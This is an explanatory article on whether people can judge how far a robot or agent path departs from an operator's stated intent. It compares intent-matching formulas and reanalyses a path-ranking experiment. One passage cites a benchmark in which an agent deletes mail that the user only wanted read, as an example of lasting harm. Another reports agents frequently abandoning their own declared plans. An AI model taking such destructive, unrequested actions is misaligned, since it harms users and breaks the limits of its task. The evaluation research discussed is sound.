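# Can people judge how far an agent's path departs from its stated intent?

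## What does it mean to judge a departure from intent accurately?

People instruct robots and software agents in ordinary language, and they often specify both a goal and how to reach it. An agent can reach the goal but not in the way they asked. Researchers have built automated measures to detect this, and they usually check a measure by comparing its output with human judgement. In doing so, they assume that people can judge how far an agent's behaviour departs from what someone asked for. People's ability to do this depends a good deal on what they have to judge.

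*A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2020) gives the example of a ground robot that has to cross a map from the upper left corner to a goal in the lower right. Obstacles and enemies stand in between, and the enemies can see the robot whenever it comes within range of their sensors. Planning software offers four paths. The top path never enters an enemy's range, the middle path is the shortest, and the bottom path keeps farthest from the obstacles. The fourth path is a compromise, fairly short and still clear of the obstacles. Suppose an operator tells the robot to go stealthily.

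The stated intent is what the operator has told the agent to achieve and how, including which objectives matter most. The three objectives on the map are stealth (spend little of the path in enemy view), speed (keep the path short) and safety (stay away from obstacles). They conflict because the detour that avoids the enemies makes the path longer. Shaikh and Goodrich drew all the paths in their experiment from the Pareto set, which contains the paths that no other available path beats on one objective without doing worse on another, so none of them is bad in itself. The shortest path becomes a poor choice once the operator has asked for stealth, and its departure is the degree to which it falls short of that intent.

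After asking people to rank paths like these, Shaikh and Goodrich suggested that people may find it easier to tell which path best fits an intent than how much another path differs from it. They left the idea for future work.

### Picking, ordering and quantifying

Judging a departure from intent can mean any of three tasks that are easy to confuse: picking the option that best matches the intent, ordering all the options from the closest match to the farthest, or quantifying how far each option is from the intent.

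The table below shows what length of each of the four paths is in enemy view, along with the answers of three imaginary judges. Only the zero for the top path comes from the published example; the other figures are illustrative.

| Path | Metres in enemy view | Judge A's order | Judge B's estimate | Judge C's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top (avoids enemies) | 0 | 1st | 0 m | 0 m |
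| Bottom (avoids obstacles) | 10 | 4th | 20 m | 14 m |
| Compromise | 15 | 3rd | 40 m | 12 m |
| Middle (shortest) | 60 | 2nd | 60 m | 58 m |

Judge A picks the right path but reasons that a short path gives the enemies less time to look, so A puts the shortest path second and gets the rest of the order backwards. Four paths can be ordered in 24 ways, and six of those put the right path first, so a judge who picks correctly can still get the order wrong in five ways. Judge B gets the whole order right but overestimates the exposure of the compromise path by 25 metres. Judge C swaps two paths in the order, though none of C's distance estimates is off by more than 4 metres.

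B would pass a test of ordering and C would score lower, although C would be more useful to anyone who needed the distances. Perfect estimates of the distances would also give the correct order, and a correct order would give the correct pick. Human estimates are imperfect, so an experimenter has to test each task separately.

### What kind of number each task needs

A British committee debated for seven years whether anyone can measure a sensation and could not agree. In response, the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) to call any assignment of numerals by rule a measurement, and then to ask which rule someone had used, because different rules produce numbers that carry different amounts of information.

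On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of the hardness of minerals, the numbers give only the order. Ordering the four paths needs an ordinal scale, and picking needs only the top of one. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences between things. Quantifying needs at least an interval scale, which would let a judge say that the gap between the compromise path and the middle path (45 metres) is nine times the gap between the bottom path and the compromise (5 metres). A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero. The judge needs one to say that the middle path departs four times as far as the compromise, or that a path does not depart at all.

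Departure seems to have a natural zero, which is a path that does everything the operator asked. When the instruction has a single goal, such as "go stealthily", departure can also be measured in metres travelled in view. An instruction with two goals, such as "go quickly and stealthily", has no single unit, because the judge has to weigh metres of exposure against metres of detour. How much detour is worth taking to avoid a metre of exposure is part of the operator's intent.

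Many studies average ranks, a practice Stevens urged caution about. Means of ordinal numbers are wrong to the extent that the steps between the numbers are unequal, and in the table the ranks 1 to 4 hide steps of 10, 5 and 45 metres. Stevens also conceded that averaging ranks often gives fruitful results. Later statisticians objected to his whole classification, notably Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), who criticised its use as a guide for designing statistical software in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. Their objection concerns which calculations an analyst may run, and a list of ranks still omits the distances.

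### Whose intent, and why degree matters

In the main studies of this question, a person states the intent and the agent carries it out. Shaikh and Goodrich (2018) explicitly assumed this in *When does a human replan?*, an earlier paper on the same kind of robot, and they counted the manner of travel as part of the intent along with the destination. Military doctrine has a similar concept, the "commander's intent", which is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state. Subordinates act on their own initiative within it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose using such a statement to set bounds for machines too.

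An agent that departs from its own declared plan is a different case. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents declare a plan and then work step by step with the plan in view. The three benchmarks covered simulated household tasks, web pages and software repair. For most combinations of model and benchmark, the agents kept to the plan's structure in roughly 22 to 45 percent of runs, and one model did so in 12 percent of runs on software repair. A person watching may not mind these departures, since the plan was the agent's idea and may have been a poor one.

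When a person gives an agent a plan, leaving that plan is a departure from stated intent. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied programming agents whose plans came from people, across 21,120 runs. It found that a subpar plan hurt performance more than having no plan, so an agent can follow its plan faithfully and still perform poorly.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants (*Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, 2018), and called this property "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). His definition concerns motives, so an assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that the operator likes them still counts as aligned, even though the operator prefers oranges. A judge of a path sees only behaviour, and evaluators of agents often use the term for behaviour. Applied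 to a path, then, intent alignment means a small departure from the stated intent, whatever produced it.

The degree of departure matters because a person or program has to decide when to interrupt. A path that was stealthy at the start can become exposed partway along if enemies move. Shaikh and Goodrich proposed in 2018 that the software keep comparing the current path with the intent. When the match fell below a threshold, the operator could keep the path or switch to a new one. They also planned to limit how often these prompts appear, to avoid irritating the operator.

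If the threshold were 30 metres in view, the robot would keep to the compromise path based on the true figures in the table, but judge B's estimate of 40 metres would trigger a needless prompt. A judge who can only rank paths can't help set the threshold, because knowing that a path ranks third doesn't show whether it is bad enough to stop for.

Evaluations of software agents require the same decision, usually with coarser scales. The scoring guideline in *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for systems that grade computer-using agents, gives a successful run 1 for intent alignment if every action serves the task. It gives 0.5 for a minor lapse with negligible effects, such as an accidental click on an advertisement, and 0 for lasting harm, such as deleting mail that the user only wanted the agent to read. Of the 439 runs with alignment labels, 380 scored 1 and 59 scored 0.5; *OSReward* excludes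 the only run that scored 0, as a safety concern. The three scores are evenly spaced, but the scale is only ordinal, because nothing in the guideline makes the step from a clean run to a stray click equal to the step from a stray click to deleted mail.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) converts severity scores into a yes-or-no verdict, counting a score of 3 or more as misalignment. Four AI models serve as judges, and at least three of them agreed on the verdict in 96.5 percent of valid runs. This suggests the judges are consistent, but they could also agree this often if the threshold were in the wrong place.

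### Three standards of accuracy

An "accurate" judgement can be one that agrees with an independent criterion, such as a measured length of path in enemy view, one that other judges share, or one that the same judge repeats a week later. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), a study of how people label data for AI, uses the standard terms, in which reliability is whether a measurement can be repeated and validity is whether it is correct. Agreement among judges and consistency over time are both kinds of reliability. Agreement with an independent criterion is evidence of validity.

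Reliability is much easier to collect, and researchers often let it stand in for validity. Harvey and colleagues call this a mistake, because annotators can agree while they all misread the concept in the same way. Judge A's idea that a short path is a stealthy one is natural enough, and a hundred judges who shared it would agree beautifully. (So would a hundred judges who gave every path the same score.)

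*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports on two panels of people who rated the same text summaries, each panel with good internal reliability (0.79 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect). An automated judge appeared strongly validated when compared with one panel but uncorrelated with human opinion when compared with the other. The reliability figures did not reveal this discrepancy, and they could not show which panel, if either, was right.

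Low agreement is ambiguous too. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) points out that it may come from poor work or from material that allows several readings. Asking the same judge twice can help to tell these apart. If judge A produces the same odd order a week later, A probably holds a stable view of what stealth means, but if the order changes, A may have been guessing. Researchers rarely run this test. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting one among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research, and one experienced annotator they interviewed said of the practice, "I don't know that that's ever been done." When the judgment is about intent, a person may also change an answer because the intent itself has changed.

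That leaves the independent criterion, which is hard to find for departure from intent because the intent is in someone's head. Harvey and colleagues use working out a speaker's intent as their example of an extremely subjective labelling task, and Christiano thought "what H wants", where H is the operator, was even harder to pin down than "trying". In the path-ranking study, nobody held the intent in the ordinary sense. The researchers wrote a sentence for each map, and participants judged the paths against it.

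Judging a departure from intent is still difficult when the intent is written down. Oota and colleagues had two people check 100 runs against plans that the agents had stated in text. The two agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even though they only had to judge whether a run had kept to its plan, not how far it had strayed.

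The words used to state an intent can also be ambiguous. "Stealthily" might mean spending few metres in view, as Shaikh and Goodrich measured it, or never passing close to an enemy. Someone who understood it the second way could reasonably swap the bottom path and the compromise. Words for importance are even less precise. Shaikh and Goodrich express intent as one number from 0 to 1 for each objective, and they chose the numbers subjectively to fit the verbal descriptions. "Somewhat important" becomes 0.2 in one of their examples and 0.1 in another.

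A researcher can decide how to interpret the instruction and use the resulting numbers as a criterion, but they still reflect only one reading of it. If a participant ranks a different path second than the criterion does, they may have misjudged the path or understood the instruction differently, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone.

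## How can the departure of a path from an intent be computed?

After settling on one reading of an instruction, a researcher can compute a departure by scoring each available path on each objective, writing the instruction as numbers on the same scale, and comparing the two. Different formulas for this comparison usually rank the same path first, but they can rank the others differently.

### From a path to its payoffs

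Planning software divides a path into short segments, gives each segment a penalty for each objective, and adds up the penalties over the whole path. For speed, the penalty is the segment's length. For safety, *Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface* (Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues) defines the penalty at each point as 1 divided by the distance to the nearest obstacle, up to a maximum of 1. A point 2 units from a wall has a penalty of 0.5, and a point 10 units away has a penalty of 0.1.

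A path's stealth cost is the sum, over all its points, of the chance that at least one enemy sees the robot. Each enemy's chance of seeing it is 1 at close range and falls linearly to 0 at the largest distance the map allows. It is also 0 if an obstacle or hill blocks the view. With two enemies whose chances are P₁ and P₂, the combined chance is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂), so chances of 0.5 and 0.4 combine to 0.7.

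By 2020, Shaikh and Goodrich were describing the stealth cost more simply, as the length of path on which an enemy can see the robot. A long stretch at the far edge of an enemy's view adds little to the stealth cost under the earlier version but a lot under this one.

Metres of path and chances of being seen have different units, so the next step is to rescale them. On each objective, a path's payoff is

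payoff = (highest cost − this path's cost) / (highest cost − lowest cost)

where the highest and lowest costs come from the set of available paths. In the earlier example, the four paths had 0, 10, 15 and 60 metres in enemy view. Their stealth payoffs are therefore 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0. A path's payoffs on all the objectives, written as a list, make up its payoff vector.

This rescaling makes each path's payoff depend on the other paths. Suppose the planner adds a fifth path with 120 metres in view. The compromise path's stealth payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.875, and the shortest path's rises from 0 to 0.5, although neither path has changed. If the operator's intent required a stealth payoff of at least 0.8, the compromise path would meet it only after the fifth path was added. Departures computed on different maps are therefore hard to compare.

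### From an instruction to an intent vector

Shaikh and Goodrich write intent as a vector with one number for each objective. The vector [0.9, 0.1, 0.2] describes an operator who cares a great deal about stealth, slightly about speed and somewhat about safety.

In an earlier study by the same researchers, people built the vector themselves in an on-screen interface called the Adverb Palette, which treats "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely" as paints to mix. A user who drags "quickly" into a dab of paint twice and "stealthily" once gets two thirds speed and one third stealth. These shares always add up to 1. The numbers in the 2020 study's vectors don't have to, and those in the vector above add up to 1.2.

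A share measures how much an objective matters relative to the others. Shaikh and Goodrich also define the 2020 numbers as degrees of importance, with 1 for an objective that is "maximally important". But their new measure compares each number with a payoff, so it treats a 0.9 for stealth as a request for a path at least nine tenths of the way from the worst available stealth to the best. The same vector can therefore be read as weights or as a target, and the two readings can lead to different paths.

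### Distance, angle and what goes wrong with them

The most familiar comparison is Euclidean distance, the straight-line gap between the intent vector I and the payoff vector p:

distance = √[(I₁ − p₁)² + (I₂ − p₂)² + …]

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two vectors:

cosine = (I₁p₁ + I₂p₂ + …) / (length of I × length of p)

It equals 1 when the payoffs stand in the same proportions as the intent, and 0 when the vectors are at right angles.

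Decision analysts also use TOPSIS and the weighted product model. TOPSIS weights the objectives, then divides an option's distance from the worst point by the sum of its distances from the worst and best points. The weighted product model raises each payoff to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. In *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, Shaikh and Goodrich (2017) compared these two formulas with cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, judging the results subjectively. Euclidean distance gave worse matches than the other three, which all gave the same ones. Shaikh and Goodrich kept cosine similarity because it was the simplest. Their interface only had to find one path for each intent, so the comparison tested only how well each formula picks a path.

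In *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, Shaikh and Goodrich then also used cosine similarity as the alarm that prompts an operator to reconsider the path. Their 2020 study describes a case in which this alarm would go off for the wrong reason.

The intent in that case is 0.1 for stealth and 0.9 for speed. A robot sets off on a path that exactly matches this intent, and then the enemies gradually move away. The payoffs in the table below come from the study, and the last three columns follow from the formulas, including the formula for the intent threshold margin given later.

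| Moment | Stealth payoff | Speed payoff | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Intent threshold margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| First check | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Second check | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Later | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0 |

The path ends up as fast as the operator asked and much stealthier, but its cosine similarity to the intent drops to 0.85. If the alarm threshold were 0.9, the robot would stop to ask about replacing a path that had improved. Euclidean distance has the same fault. Shaikh and Goodrich say they missed the problem because their earlier test paths were spread across the Pareto set, so some path always pointed in nearly the same direction as the intent.

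Cosine similarity can also understate a departure. A path with payoffs [0.05, 0.45] has a perfect score of 1 against the same intent, although it delivers only half of what the operator asked for on each objective.

### The intent threshold margin

Shaikh and Goodrich instead measure departure by how much of the intent the operator would have to give up before a path became acceptable. A path satisfies the intent when its payoff on every objective is at least as high as the intent value, and higher payoffs carry no penalty. If a path falls short, an algorithm lowers all the intent values a little and checks again.

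In the experiment, each step lowered every value in the intent by 15 percent of its original size, so an intent of [0.3, 0.8] became [0.255, 0.68], then [0.21, 0.56]. Paths that satisfy the original intent form the first group. Whenever a step allows more paths to satisfy the lowered intent, those paths form the next group. The algorithm stops when it has placed every path.

A formula gives the same result without the steps. If the operator gives up a fraction m of every intent value, objective k requires a payoff of at least (1 − m)Iₖ. A path meets that requirement when m is at least (Iₖ − pₖ)/Iₖ, which is its shortfall as a fraction of what the operator asked for. It has to meet the requirement on every objective, so the largest shortfall decides:

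margin = the largest value of (Iₖ − pₖ)/Iₖ over all objectives k, or 0 if that value is negative

Objectives with an intent value of 0 don't affect the calculation. In the example with the retreating enemies, neither payoff ever falls below the intent, so the margin stays at 0 and no alarm goes off.

The stepwise version is coarser than the formula. Seven steps of 15 percent push every requirement below zero, so the algorithm can form at most eight groups. Shaikh and Goodrich planned nine paths for each map, so at least two paths on each map must have tied. They then showed participants four paths from different groups, which means the metric ranks they compared with people's rankings contain no ties.

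The paper calls the final number an L1 norm, which is a sum, but its formula takes a maximum. The choice could change which of two paths ranks closer to the intent. Against an intent of [0.3, 0.8], a path with payoffs [0.24, 0.64] falls 20 percent short on both objectives, and a path with payoffs [0.21, 0.8] falls 30 percent short on one. The first path is closer by the maximum (20 against 30), and the second is closer by the sum (30 against 40). A maximum suits an operator who would reject a path for one serious failing, whatever its other merits.

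Dividing by the intent value has the odd effect of making the same shortfall count more on a minor objective. Missing an intent value of 0.8 by 0.1 gives a margin of 12.5 percent, while missing an intent value of 0.3 by 0.1 gives 33 percent. A path with a payoff of 0 on any objective in the intent has a margin of 100 percent, the highest possible, however little the operator cares about that objective. Because of the rescaling, every objective has at least one such path.

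This could affect Shaikh and Goodrich's illustration. They say that the top path on their map, which avoids all the enemies, best matches the intent [0.9, 0.1, 0.2]. If that path were also the longest one available, its speed payoff would be 0 and its margin would be 1. The intents in the experiment involved only one or two objectives, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Coming close or better

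Researchers in decision support had identified the problem with distance much earlier. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, proposed that people should guide a choice by naming a desirable outcome instead of a set of weights, and concluded that any outcome would work, attainable or not. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, explains why a program should not minimise the distance to that outcome. The distance shrinks as a result approaches the goal but grows again once the result passes it, whereas people want, in his phrase, "coming close or better".

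He replaced distance with an "achievement function". In its simplest form, written with the symbols used here, it is

achievement = the smallest value of (pₖ − Iₖ) + ε × the sum of all (pₖ − Iₖ)

where ε is a small positive number. The score is 0 for a path exactly on target, positive for a path that beats the target on every objective, and negative for one that falls clearly short on any of them. Apart from scaling, the first term is the intent threshold margin with its sign reversed and without the floor at 0. The second term separates paths whose worst gaps are equal.

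When several paths satisfy the intent, the floor gives them all a margin of 0, even though their achievement scores can still differ. Wierzbicki compares this with two kinds of staff working for a manager. One kind stops once it reaches the target, which is how the economist Herbert Simon thought people really make decisions (he called it satisficing). The other kind keeps improving the result. The floor does no harm in an alarm, which only has to detect a shortfall, but a planner choosing among satisfactory paths needs a measure that distinguishes between them.

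Wierzbicki also scales the gaps differently in some versions, dividing each gap by the distance from the target to the best available value, which is 1 − Iₖ for payoffs. With an intent of [0.3, 0.8], a shortfall of 0.1 then counts as 0.14 on stealth and 0.5 on speed, or three and a half times as much on speed. Under the intent threshold margin, the same shortfall counts more on stealth, the objective with the lower number. Wierzbicki's scaling seems more natural for an operator who gave speed the higher number because speed matters more. It is undefined for an intent value of exactly 1, where the divisor is zero.

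The method also covers objectives that a person wants to keep near a level, such as following a vehicle at 50 metres. For these, going past the target is a departure too. Wierzbicki notes that his function can be equivalent to a distance only if all the objectives are of this kind. "Quickly", "stealthily" and "safely" are not, so the function is not equivalent to a distance for an intent that includes any of them.

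### Four paths in two orders

A small example shows how much the choice of formula can matter. The intent is 0.3 for stealth and 0.8 for speed, and the four paths come from a larger Pareto set. The last column gives the sum of each path's payoffs weighted by the intent values, so a higher number is better.

| Path | Payoffs (stealth, speed) | Intent threshold margin | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Weighted sum |
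| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.32, 0.79 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| P | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Q | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| R | 1.00, 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.38 |

The intent threshold margin ranks the paths from closest to farthest as A, P, Q, R, while cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank them as A, Q, P, R. P is a little slower and far stealthier than the operator asked. Q is faster than the operator asked but loses two thirds of the stealth. P's extra stealth adds to its departure under cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, but not under the margin.

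Treating the intent as a target doesn't determine a single ranking either. With Wierzbicki's scaling, the worst gap is −0.5 for P and −0.29 for Q, so Q comes second again. The ranking also depends on the step size. With steps of 15 percent, A and P both qualify at the first step and tie.

The margin and cosine similarity ranked the four chosen paths identically on eight of Shaikh and Goodrich's nine maps. On the other map, they ranked the second and third paths in opposite orders, which is the same disagreement as the one over P and Q.

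The weighted sum uses the intent as weights and ranks P first and A third. The weighted product model also ranks P first. Shaikh and Goodrich's replanning paper mentions a weighted sum of costs as one way to specify the path an operator wants, then uses cosine similarity for the matching.

No choice of weights would put A first. On a graph of the payoffs, A lies below the straight line from Q to P, so either Q or P always has a higher weighted sum than A. Wierzbicki notes that, in general, weighted sums can miss good outcomes when the options are separate points or form a set with a dent in it. The replanning paper assumes that the Pareto set has no such dents.

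An operator who means "speed matters nearly three times as much as stealth" should therefore get P, and one who means "give me about this much of each" should get A.

### Why the first place is safer than the second

Euclidean distance is a norm, a rule for assigning a length to a vector. The sum of the gaps and the largest gap are two others. Wierzbicki mentions in a footnote that all norms are equivalent when the number of objectives is finite. Each norm is then at most a fixed multiple of any other. With two objectives, for instance, the Euclidean distance is between 1 and √2 (about 1.41) times the largest gap.

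A path that is very close to the intent under one norm is therefore close under all of them. In the example, Q is ten times as far from the intent as A in Euclidean distance. Using the largest gap instead can change that ratio by a factor of at most 1.41, so A is still closer. When two paths are at similar distances, the choice of norm can change which one is closer. For example, if one path has gaps of 0.3 and 0.3 and another has gaps of 0.4 and 0, the second is closer in Euclidean distance (0.40 against 0.42), but the first is closer by largest gap (0.3 against 0.4).

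A path near the intent must have a small intent threshold margin and a high cosine similarity, even though neither measure is a norm. The margin can't exceed the path's Euclidean distance from the intent divided by the smallest nonzero intent value. For A, that limit is about 0.07. The sine of the angle between the path and intent vectors can't exceed the same distance divided by the length of the intent vector, so A's cosine similarity is above 0.999.

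A path can have a margin of 0 and still be far from the intent, as the robot's path was after the enemies left. But if a Pareto set contains a path that matches the intent exactly, no path with different payoffs can tie with it on either the margin or cosine similarity, because no path in the set can beat another. To tie on the margin, a path would have to reach every intent value and exceed at least one, so it would beat the exact match. To tie on cosine similarity, its payoffs would have to be in the same proportions as the intent but all larger or all smaller, so one of the two paths would beat the other.

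So if a Pareto set contains a path that matches the intent exactly, all three measures must rank it first, and they will usually rank a near-exact match first too. When an experimenter includes such a near-exact match, the correct answer to the picking task hardly depends on which of the three measures is used, but the correct order of the other paths still may. This argument doesn't cover the weighted sum, which doesn't measure how close a path is to the intent.

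### Distance on the map

None of these formulas uses a path's location except through its payoffs. In *Evaluating path planning in human-robot teams*, Perelman, Mueller and Schaefer (2017) discuss ALCAMP (Algorithm for finding the Least Cost Areal Mapping between Paths), a tool that compares the routes themselves. It pairs points along two routes, in order, to minimize the total area between them, and that area is the divergence. Perelman and colleagues present the tool as a way to quantify how a person's planned path differs from an algorithm's.

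Geometric divergence can be unrelated to departure from intent. Two routes around opposite sides of a lake may be equally long, equally hidden and equally clear of obstacles. Their payoffs are the same, so every measure above gives them the same departure, although the area between them is large. Two routes on either side of a wall enclose almost no area, but an enemy may see all of one and none of the other. Departure from an instruction such as "go stealthily" should therefore be computed from payoffs, but area is a much better guide when the operator has drawn a route and told the robot to follow it.

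Some operators may care about both the match with the intent and the way a path goes around obstacles. In 2018, Shaikh and Goodrich proposed that the software should also prompt the operator when a new path goes around obstacles differently from the current one, even if the match with the intent stays the same. In the replanning study, 50 people looked at images of these prompts and of prompts about a lost match, and they were not significantly more satisfied with either kind. If an operator objects to going around the other side of a building even though all the payoffs are equal, the operator probably has an objective that the intent vector leaves out.

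## What happened when people ranked robot paths against a stated intent?

In a 2020 experiment by Shaikh and Goodrich, people ranked four robot paths by how well each one matched an instruction. Most people's choice of best path matched the ranking given by the intent threshold margin. Their rankings of the other three matched it less closely, though still better than chance. Because people only ranked the paths, the experiment can't show how well they would have judged the size of each departure.

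### How the experiment worked

Shaikh and Goodrich prepared 14 maps, each showing the robot's start and goal, the obstacles and the enemies. They used five for training and nine for the test. For each map, their planner produced nine paths from the Pareto set, and they wrote one English sentence stating the intent. On five of the test maps the sentence named a single objective, such as "go quickly", on two it combined speed with stealth, and on two it combined stealth with safety. The researchers converted each sentence into an intent vector, while participants ranked the paths using the sentence itself.

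For each map, Shaikh and Goodrich sorted the nine paths by margin, which is how much of the intent an operator must give up to accept a path. They kept four: one from the group closest to the intent, one from the farthest group, and two from roughly the second and third quarters of the order. They also ran a pilot study to check that the paths differed enough to justify the full experiment. People would probably have agreed with the margin less if they had ranked all nine paths, because some had nearly equal margins.

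The participants were 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each received $3. After training that included definitions of the three objectives, they ranked the four paths on each map from 1 (best match) to 4. The whole survey took a median of 14.4 minutes. Shaikh and Goodrich discarded data from two people who took less than five minutes and lost one person's data to a technical fault, which left 47 participants.

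The researchers tested three hypotheses. They say in a footnote that they didn't register these in advance because they learned about the practice only after collecting the data.

| Hypothesis | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People's ranks for a path don't differ significantly from its metric rank | A t-test for each of the 36 paths | No significant difference for 22 of 36, at p = 0.001 |
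| The same, for the group's average ranks | Correlation between average rank and metric rank | 0.91 |
| People's rankings of a map correlate strongly with the metric's | Spearman's correlation for each of 423 rankings | Mean of 0.707 |
| Paths with larger margins get worse ranks | Correlation between margin and average rank | 0.82 |

Spearman's correlation compares two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means they agree perfectly, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

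The 0.91 comes from averaging over 47 people, which cancels many of their individual errors and makes the group look more accurate than its members. With four paths, someone who swaps two adjacent paths scores 0.8, and someone who swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth scores 0.6. The average participant scored 0.707, about halfway between. A robot usually has one operator, so 0.707 is the better guide to how closely an operator's ranking would match the margin's.

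### Why 22 out of 36 is weak evidence of agreement

The t-tests compared people's average rank for each path with its metric rank. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the true average difference were zero. A small p-value is evidence of a difference, but a large one isn't evidence that there is none, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

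The strict threshold makes this worse. Researchers who run 36 tests often lower the threshold to avoid false alarms, and 0.001 is reasonable when they hope to find differences. But Shaikh and Goodrich hoped to find no differences, so the lower threshold made it easier for a path to pass. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only 9 of the 36 would have passed, counting one with a printed p-value of exactly 0.05 and one with no p-value.

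The test was lenient. The best path on map 1 passed with an average rank of 1.3 and a p-value of 0.0032, but it would have failed if twice as many participants had given the same spread of answers.

For the best path, the test is also unnecessary. Nobody can rank a path higher than first, so its average rank is exactly 1 only if everyone ranks it first, and a single dissenter proves that the average differs from 1. For a path in the middle, the test can miss disagreement. If half the participants ranked it first and half ranked it third, its average would be 2, and it would pass as a perfect second although nobody had ranked it second.

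An equivalence test would have suited the hypothesis better. In such a test, researchers decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, perhaps a quarter of a rank, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Shaikh and Goodrich describe the support from individual ranks as marginal and rely more on the correlation of 0.91.

### The average ranks, map by map

The table below gives each path's average rank, with the median in brackets. The last column and the last two rows were calculated from the published figures.

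| Map and intent | Metric rank 1 | Metric rank 2 | Metric rank 3 | Metric rank 4 | Mean individual correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, speed and stealth | 1.30 (1) | 2.45 (3) | 3.70 (4) | 2.55 (2) | 0.50 |
| 2, speed and stealth | 1.23 (1) | 2.15 (2) | 2.81 (3) | 3.81 (4) | 0.84 |
| 3, one objective | 1.19 (1) | 2.09 (2) | 3.34 (3) | 3.38 (3) | 0.78 |
| 4, one objective | 1.28 (1) | 1.98 (2) | 2.91 (3) | 3.83 (4) | 0.86 |
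| 5, stealth and safety | 1.49 (1) | 2.66 (2) | 2.55 (3) | 3.30 (3) | 0.53 |
| 6, stealth and safety | 1.23 (1) | 2.38 (2) | 2.96 (3) | 3.43 (4) | 0.72 |
| 7, one objective | 1.15 (1) | 2.60 (3) | 3.26 (3) | 3.00 (3) | 0.62 |
| 8, one objective | 1.00 (1) | 2.68 (3) | 2.66 (3) | 3.66 (4) | 0.80 |
| 9, one objective | 1.40 (1) | 1.94 (2) | 3.22 (3) | 3.34 (4) | 0.71 |
| Average | 1.25 | 2.33 | 3.05 | 3.37 | 0.71 |
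| Maps where the median matches | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 | |

The last column is possible because Spearman's correlation for four untied ranks is a weighted sum of those ranks. The average correlation on a map therefore follows from the average ranks. Over all nine maps the calculation gives 0.706, which agrees with the published 0.707 apart from rounding. (The four averages on map 9 add up to 9.9 instead of 10, so one of them may contain a small error.)

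The metric's best path always had a median rank of first among participants, but the median ranks of the other paths sometimes differed from the metric's. Shaikh and Goodrich therefore suggest, though they did not test it, that people may find it easier "to determine when a path best matches intent" than to judge the size of a departure.

The paper doesn't report how many people ranked the best path first, but the average ranks give a range. Anyone who didn't rank it first placed it second, third or fourth, so an average of 1.25 means that between 75 and 92 percent of the rankings put it first, compared with 25 percent by chance. On map 8, all 47 people put it first, while on map 5 the share was between 51 and 84 percent.

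The medians for the other paths are harder to interpret. Those in the third column match on eight maps, almost as good a result as for the best path. But one of those matches is on map 7, where all three of the lower paths have a median of 3, so people did not tell the third path apart from the other two. On map 5, the medians even put two paths in the opposite order from the averages.

Comparing the best path with the worst is fairer, because each is at one end of the scale and people can misplace it in only one direction. On average, people ranked the best path 0.25 places from where the metric put it and the worst path 0.63 places. Their ranking of the worst path was farther off on seven of the nine maps. In the t-tests, people's ranks differed significantly from the metric's for the best path on two maps and for the worst path on six.

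People and the metric disagreed more about the bottom of the order than about the top, and careless answers don't explain this gap. If about 17 percent of the rankings were random and the rest matched the metric exactly, the best path would still have an average rank of 1.25, but the worst would average 3.75 rather than 3.37.

The disagreements were mostly small. On five maps, the group's average ranks matched the metric's order for all four paths. On the other four maps, they swapped one pair of adjacently ranked paths, and on maps 5 and 8 the swapped paths were only 0.11 and 0.02 apart.

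Map 1 is the large exception. Participants gave the path that the metric ranked last a median rank of second, and they put the path that the metric ranked third last, with an average rank of 3.70. They agreed too strongly to have been guessing, so either many of them made the same misjudgement or the metric misrepresented what "quickly and stealthily" meant to them.

Individuals agreed with the metric somewhat more on the maps with one objective (an average correlation of 0.75) than on those with two (0.65). With only five maps of one kind and four of the other, this difference could easily be due to chance. The correlations for the two kinds of map also overlap a lot. People agreed with the metric more on map 2, which had two objectives, than on four of the five maps with one.

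### How much of the agreement comes from the best path

Someone who always puts the best path first but orders the other three at random will still appear to agree with the metric. The six possible orders have correlations with the metric of 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.6. Across many such people, the average ranks would be 1, 3, 3 and 3, which correlate with the metric ranks at 0.77. A validation study could report that as strong agreement, even though the judges couldn't tell how to order three of the four paths.

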